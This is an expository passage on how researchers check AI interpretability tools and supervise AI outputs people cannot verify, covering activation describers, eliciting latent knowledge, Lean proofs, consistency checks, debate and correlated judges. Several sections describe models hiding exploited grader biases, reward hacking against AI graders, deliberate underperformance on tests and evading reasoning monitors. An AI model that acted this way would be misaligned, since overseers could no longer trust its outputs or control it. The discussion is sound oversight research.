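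Many descriptions also contain false claims. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that deleting a true claim usually hurt the rebuilding more than deleting a false one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during their training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that false claims can increase in other models, and that a different training reward limits the increase. All these tests cover claims about the text, which people can check by reading it, so they don't show how often claims about the model's reasons are false.

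### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this difficulty before most of these tools existed. Its example is an AI system that predicts what cameras will show. Suppose a thief takes a diamond guarded by a camera and puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The video looks fine, but the predictor's activations may represent the theft, since that helps to predict what happens next. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and reveals such facts.

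The obvious way to train the reporter is to show it many cases in which people know whether the diamond is safe, and reward correct answers. A direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, would do well at this, but so would a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and people can't label those cases correctly, so the direct translator never earns more reward than the human simulator.

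A rule that excludes the human simulator is hard to find. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, because a reporter that only imagines a person's beliefs might ignore that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter could use the internal state as a random number to choose among the situations that fit the video. Its answers would then depend on the internal state without describing what that state represents.

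Natural language autoencoders start out close to the human simulator, which is the wrong kind of reporter. Before the main training, the verbalizer learned to imitate summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed from the text what another language model would be "thinking about". Training on real activations then changed the descriptions.

### Comparison with a reader of the text

A description should reveal something a reader couldn't get from the text the model received. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. One version of a language model received only the activations the text produced, and another received only the text. For Llama 3, both versions answered 64% of the questions correctly. For Ministral, the first scored 61% and the second 68%.

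The team also trained a program to recover the original text from the activations. Llama 3 got 82% of the currency questions right when it read this recovered text, while the describer got 79% right using the activations. The describer might therefore have recovered the text and answered from general knowledge. When the describer knew facts that the model it was describing did not, it often answered from its own knowledge. Many activation oracles have this confound built in, because the oracle and the model it describes can share all but a small added set of weights (*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, 2026).

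Bazzani and Mossing found a case in which descriptions did help. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This is good evidence that the descriptions contained something the model could not otherwise report. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a stronger model could use. The verbalizer is a further-trained copy of Qwen and may have learned to make some of these inferences itself.

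### Null controls on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it makes a good null control, like the recordings of dripping taps suggested earlier for the whale coda generator. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. They labelled and scored the features automatically.

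The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, and the gap between them was wider in the smallest models. The method could still give low scores, since they were near chance when the researchers replaced the numbers representing each word with fresh noise.

The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A random network still carries information about which word it received, so a feature can respond reliably to "small", and a label about size can be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every layer, or stage of processing. In the trained networks, features at later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. The average label score did not reflect this difference. A high score therefore shows that a label fits a pattern,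 but the pattern may come from the input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several methods for explaining neural networks, including some that test causes, can give plausible explanations of random networks. It compares these results to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

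Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder but left the language model intact. The partly random autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activation | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Using a label to predict when its feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
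| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The features were not entirely random in one version, where each feature's direction could move until its similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8. It could therefore reach a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a useful direction. Even so, the standard tests barely distinguished free learning from severely restricted learning.

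The same team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, combining about 20 in each. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. Animal researchers can't run this check, because they have no whale whose codas are made of known parts.

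### Changing the activation

Playback tests whether listeners use a signal. The nearest equivalent in a neural network is to change an activation and see whether this changes the output of the later layers, which take the place of listeners.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of verse ending in "grab it", which it normally rhymed with "rabbit". At the end of that line, before the model had written the rhyme, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. If Δ is the difference between the two and h the original activation, they replaced h with

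h + α × (length of h) × Δ / (length of Δ),

where α sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked about half the time, and some of the resulting verses were odd.

Adding a mouse-like pattern might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, Opus had instructions that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, Opus gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit did not include the word "odd" or any number, so this is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used. But the behaviour depended on small details of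 the set-up, and the team could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

An edit might also work when the original description is wrong. The reconstructor can turn "even numbers are penalised" into an activation whether or not the model was representing a reward. A useful control would be to make the same edit to a plausible description written by someone who had never seen the activation. If that changed the output as often, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can steer the model, but it would provide little evidence about the verbalizer. The last row of the table above gives a similar reason for caution, because partly random autoencoders were just as good for editing.

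Researchers can also change the situation and check whether the descriptions change as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, which is when a model represents its situation as a test. They obtained descriptions at 50 points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as "aware" if any description referred to a test. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) as aware, and more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned being tested. Rewriting the questions to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

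The direction of these changes is more informative than the percentages. If each description has a probability *f* of being flagged by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of flagging a response is

1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰.

An *f* of 0.08% gives about 4%, while 0.5% gives 22%. A very small increase in mistakes on exam-like text could therefore look like a large increase in awareness. One description that counted as aware mentioned a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known science test). The model may have represented the style of the question without representing that anyone was testing it.

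### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can create ground truth by training a model to keep a secret. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that each gave hints about a hidden word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. Their oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. With models that secretly followed a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best such earlier method 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret tested, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

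They also trained models on made-up facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle the activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracle had learned from the original model, which had never encountered these facts, so it couldn't get the answer from the text or its own knowledge. For the openly available models, it was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, while the models themselves could answer more than 80% of such questions. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. The oracle therefore got some real information from the activations but missed most of it, and it often answered confidently when it was wrong.

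Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a harder case, a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit 47 supposed biases in the program that graded its answers, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. By reading descriptions of the model's activations, an AI agent could discover that the model had learned about the biases, without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The describer had to read the right layer, since descriptions from one trained on a later layer included individual biases but not the idea behind them. The team also changed the marking rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which was reasonable but probably helped the describer.

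*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained further on activations from models keeping planted secrets can lose the ability to detect particular concepts instead of getting better at it.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to find, because a hidden word appears in the description but nowhere in the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The input names "max" and "min" had misled it, since it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

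The team collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Opus saw either the conversation alone or the conversation plus access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested, and predictors from two other companies gave the same result. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

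Predicting behaviour on new inputs is the strictest of these checks, because a description can't pass by being fluent or by repeating the prompt. A description that fails may still be accurate about what the model represents without explaining why it acts as it does, just as an accurate list of the sounds in a bat's call may not explain why the bats are quarrelling. Some effects may also be impossible to predict from activations without running the experiment.

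The result also affects how much credit descriptions deserve for suggesting explanations. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian, even before the prompt contained any plausible cue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for faulty training data. They found English prompts paired with answers in other languages, which independently confirmed the hypothesis. But Karvonen and colleagues examined this and three other published cases and found that Opus could guess each cause from an account of the behaviour alone.

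### What full access makes easier

Much of this work would be impossible with animals. Researchers can run a model 30 times on the same prompt, change one word and run it 30 times again, without causing the boredom or agitation that may have driven Twain away from the loudspeaker. They can also record every activation, copy the model exactly, and give one copy a fact that the other lacks. These controls remove most of the sampling problems in the elephant and dolphin studies, but a team that tests one model on one type of prompt can still generalise too far.

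Researchers with access to a network's internal states still have to decide where to look and how to describe what they find. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens, or pieces of words, for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every point in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Some of what a model represents may have no short English name. Researchers may also alter an activation into one that the model would never produce by itself, whereas a good playback experiment uses a call that the animals actually make.

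A further difficulty is that the describer has learned from human writing how a thinking machine might plausibly explain itself. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by using a language model to reward statements that the text confirmed and penalise those it contradicted. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they did it only briefly at the end. The reward could apply only to statements that someone could check. Nobody could check the claim that a line of code was a trick to mislead a grader, so a describer could become very accurate about the text without getting any better at judging such claims.

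## AI answers and research that people cannot check

AI systems now write proofs, forecasts and research plans that few people could check by reading them. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't fully check themselves. Some of these methods closely resemble the checks on animal decoding. For certain AI outputs, though, researchers can create a ground truth, which allows a better check.

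### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

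None of the three came with a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a program that does this checking, and it rejects an argument broken by a sign error. People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

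About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains why compiling the code isn't enough. Lean also compiles code in which a placeholder stands in for a missing proof or an added axiom assumes what the code should prove. Someone has to rule these out and check that the statement in the code is the one in the paper. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since a false statement has no genuine proof for Lean to accept. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse. If the code required the exponent to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would hold trivially and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

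For around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the code covers a corollary in the paper instead. An expert can usually compare the code's statement with the paper's easily, but not always. The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, much as a wrong dictionary should eventually produce nonsense.

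A proof checker also makes it harmless to try many problems and publish only the successes. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model received about 4,000 problems. About 3,600 of them do not appear in the release. If the model had answered all of those wrongly, a check that missed only 1% of wrong answers would have let about 36 wrong answers into the release.

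### Choosing between research proposals

No tool can check whether a research plan is good the way Lean checks a proof. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead measured agreement with experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher favoured the same one an estimated 77% of the time.

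The best model, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. It scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly, so more reasoning seems to help. But later models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on other tests, scored near chance.

Fable 5's mistakes were not spread evenly. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall score, its accuracy on the other 18 pairs was only about

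(0.60 × 92 − 0.69 × 74) / 18 ≈ 23%.

A judge that couldn't tell good proposals from bad would get about half of those right, so a score this low suggests a systematic error. Baig and colleagues found a likely cause. When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points.

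The human standard is also rather weak. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark can't show whether the ones experts preferred would have led to better research.

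Models do far better when an experiment can test their answers. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended machine-learning problems and had them design experiments, which a separate program ran. Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, using computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers.

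*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science: the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that people can hand over a problem even to an AI they don't trust if success is measured by an easily verified number. Someone still has to decide which numbers are worth improving, and it is hard to find one that measures whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

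### Looking for contradictions

People can sometimes show that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. If a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of getting past the first round, at least one of those figures must be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. They look for a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between the true answers, then test whether the model f respects it:

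P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests whether Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person, rates positions consistently. Leela's ratings run from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. The rating should also barely change after a player makes the only legal move or the move Leela recommends.

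| Change that should not matter | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.1 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White and Black | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

The large errors are rare but easy for an amateur to recognise. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then lowered the chance to 0% after Black played it. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for positions where Leela would fail found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

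Passing these tests proves very little. An engine that rated every position 0 would pass all four, and so would one that was consistently wrong about a certain kind of endgame. Fluri and colleagues present the method only as a way to find errors. The shuffle test for translations can also miss consistent errors, since a translator can pass it while always swapping "squid" and "octopus".

Frequent contradictions may still be a sign that a model's other answers are unreliable. On TASTE, reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and Baig and colleagues found that models with larger changes tended to be less accurate. Most of those models scored close to chance, so the link might be weaker or stronger among more accurate models.

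### Letting the answers vouch for each other

Consistency can also help to choose answers. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a set of questions and no correct labels. In the version for large datasets, a language model labels every question, and a program repairs labels that contradict each other. The program then divides the questions into several parts, trains the model on all but one of them and has it relabel the part left out. It cycles through the parts repeatedly, then trains the model on the final labels.

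The method favours labels that the model can predict from one another. This can work because a language model has already learned a lot about subjects such as arithmetic, so it can easily continue the pattern that correct labels form. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched training on correct labels.

But a set of questions can contain more than one coherent pattern. Suppose that most people are wrong about some of the questions. "What is true" and "what people believe" are then both coherent ways to label the set, and a model trained on human writing may find the second slightly easier. Say it predicts each label from the others with probability 0.95 if the labels follow popular belief and 0.93 if they follow the truth. Over 1,000 questions, the product of these probabilities favours popular belief by a factor of

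(0.95 / 0.93)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7 billion.

Adding more questions of the same kind would strengthen the preference for the wrong labels. This is the human simulator from the discussion of latent knowledge, but here it arises without any human labels.

A few trusted labels could correct a model that has learned popular belief instead of truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* treats coherence optimization as partly supervised, with coherence guiding how a model generalises from the labels people have. However, a trusted label can separate truth from popular belief only on a question where the two differ, and people are least likely to have trusted labels for those questions.

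### Learning from weaker supervisors

People can also label examples as well as they can and train a stronger model on those labels. If their mistakes are random, the model can't learn to predict them and may learn the correct pattern instead. Researchers can test this method on questions with known answers, using labels from a small model in place of people's, but the test is informative only if the small model makes the kinds of mistakes that people make.

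*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gives some evidence that a model can improve on its supervisors in this limited sense. People comparing research ideas agreed with each other 61% of the time. A model trained on experts' comparisons in biology matched their choices on new pairs 69% of the time for novelty and 62% for feasibility. The best general-purpose scoring model matched them 49% and 53% of the time.

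A model can match experts more often than they match each other because it doesn't share each expert's random errors. Suppose there is a common standard, and each expert follows it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

which equals 61% when *q* is about 0.73. A model that had learned the standard perfectly would therefore match any one expert about 73% of the time.

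That standard includes the experts' shared errors. If the experts all overrate fashionable topics, the trained model will too, and this will raise its score on new pairs. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit. It labels 1,099 machine-learning proposals with soundness scores from conference reviewers. Ho, Liu and colleagues audited the proposals against the original papers, but the reviewers could all have missed the same flaw.

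### Having models argue

In a debate, two models defend different answers and a less capable judge, human or machine, decides between them. The hope is that pointing out a flaw is easier than finding the right answer. If one debater claims that a long proof fails at line 40, the judge only has to understand line 40. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* includes debate among the methods that have matched training on correct labels.

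Debate should work best when a disagreement depends on something the judge can check. It is less promising for research proposals, where two competent people can disagree about whether a technique will work without either having made an identifiable mistake. It also fails if neither debater notices the flaw, or if the wrong side is more persuasive.

The discussions among researchers in TASTE give some idea of what argument can achieve, although they were not debates in this sense because nobody had to defend a side. Across all the judgements, agreement with colleagues outside the discussion was 53% before the researchers talked and 49% afterwards. Among judgements in which researchers said they were strongly confident, it rose from 59% to 68%. The discussions do not seem to have made the judgements more reliable in general. They may have made confidence a better guide to which judgements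 to trust, but this is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

### Waiting for events

Some answers that nobody can check today will become checkable later. If a model gives an event the probability *p*, researchers can wait and then score the forecast as

(p − o)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 80% earns 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

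A model's accuracy can be judged fairly well from many forecasts, but hardly at all from one. If a model gives 100 unrelated events a 70% chance each and 70 of them happen, its forecasts look accurate. If each event really had a 60% chance, 70 or more would happen only about 2.5% of the time. The events must be unrelated because 100 forecasts about one election would mostly be right or wrong together.

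*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six language models read scientific literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Later publications are a real outcome that nobody could have adjusted to suit the models. But a proposal that resembles nothing published in 2026 might be a bad idea or one that everybody overlooked, and the comparison counts both as misses.

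Scoring claims by later events is the closest equivalent to seeing where the bees fly. It is of little use for claims where an error would matter most, such as a claim that a safety method will still work in much more capable systems, because the answer may come too late to act on.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

When people can't check an answer, they often ask a second model to check it. As with the elephant study's two checks, this adds little if both models fail in the same cases. On TASTE, models tended to pick whichever proposal answered the question more directly, so a second model would probably have confirmed many of the first one's mistakes.

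Models can also favour writing like their own. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) therefore used a judge from a different model family than the models whose answers it scored. The judge picked the known better answer in 14 of 20 pairs on one dataset, 12 of 20 on another and 26 of 40 on a third. Coin flips would get at least 12 of 20 right about a quarter of the time, so the paper overstates the second result when it calls all three clearly above chance. The combined 52 of 80 is convincing evidence of some ability, but a judge that is wrong about a third of the time gives only weak evidence of which answer is better. Its errors also aren't fully independent of the other models' errors, because different model families learn from much of the same text.

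Adding judges helps less than one might expect. If 25 judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time. Suppose instead that the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.3. The panel is then worth only about

25 / (1 + 24 × 0.3) ≈ 3

independent judges, and a majority of three is right about 65% of the time.

Benchmarks can overlap in the same way. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Most of the differences between models were explained by three underlying factors: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Good results on all eight benchmarks should therefore count as far fewer than eight separate tests passed.

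### Models that learn to pass

Developers train AI models against checks, and this training rewards any answer that passes, even if it is wrong. Animals can also learn to satisfy an examiner, as the horse Clever Hans did, but wild sperm whales have no stake in whether a researcher's hypothesis looks right and have had no training on the tests that researchers apply to their codas.

Training can make a check useless. In the earlier invented example, 90% of right decodings and 30% of wrong ones passed a check, so passing raised the chance that a decoding was right from 10% to 25%. If training taught a model to make 90% of its wrong answers pass too, a decoding that passed would again have only a 10% chance of being right.

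Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but training on AI graders' scores would tend to produce this behavior. Even a proof checker can have a bug, as Lean did in 2026, and a model rewarded only for getting proofs accepted would be rewarded for exploiting one. People can fix such a bug and recheck the old proofs, but it is much harder to correct a human judge's blind spots and redo the old judgments.

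The usual remedy is to keep some checks out of training, such as the recordings of unfamiliar bats that the fruit bat program still needs. Chen and colleagues let their agents optimise one set of benchmarks, then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits lasting several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over. A check kept out of training gradually loses its value if developers reject every model that fails it and try again, because this selects models that pass for any reason.

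A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, for example by deliberately doing badly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues can detect naive versions of this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is. In its common form, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* the question's difficulty and *a* how sharply the question separates strong from weak. A model that fails easy questions while answering hard ones produces a very unlikely pattern. A more careful model could fail only the hard questions, and would then look just like a weaker model.

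Reading what a model writes while it reasons may reveal such a plan, though not reliably. OpenAI found that its Astra models could evade the programs that monitor this reasoning when told to, and concluded that auditors also need other methods. The descriptions of internal activity discussed earlier are one candidate.

As with activations, AI researchers have a great advantage over biologists because they can rerun, vary and question a model at will. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela on hundreds of thousands of chess positions, and the TASTE team could hide a question or reverse the order of two proposals and ask the model again.

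Outsiders can measure how often a model makes mistakes only if they can run it repeatedly, and TechSpot reports that researchers objected to OpenAI keeping its mathematical model closed. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check the model's Lean proofs, but people outside the company can't rerun it to find out how often it makes sign errors. Repeated runs are also much better at exposing mistakes a model makes occasionally than mistakes it makes every time. If a model always favours the proposal that answers the question most directly, every run will produce the same preference until someone hides the question from it.
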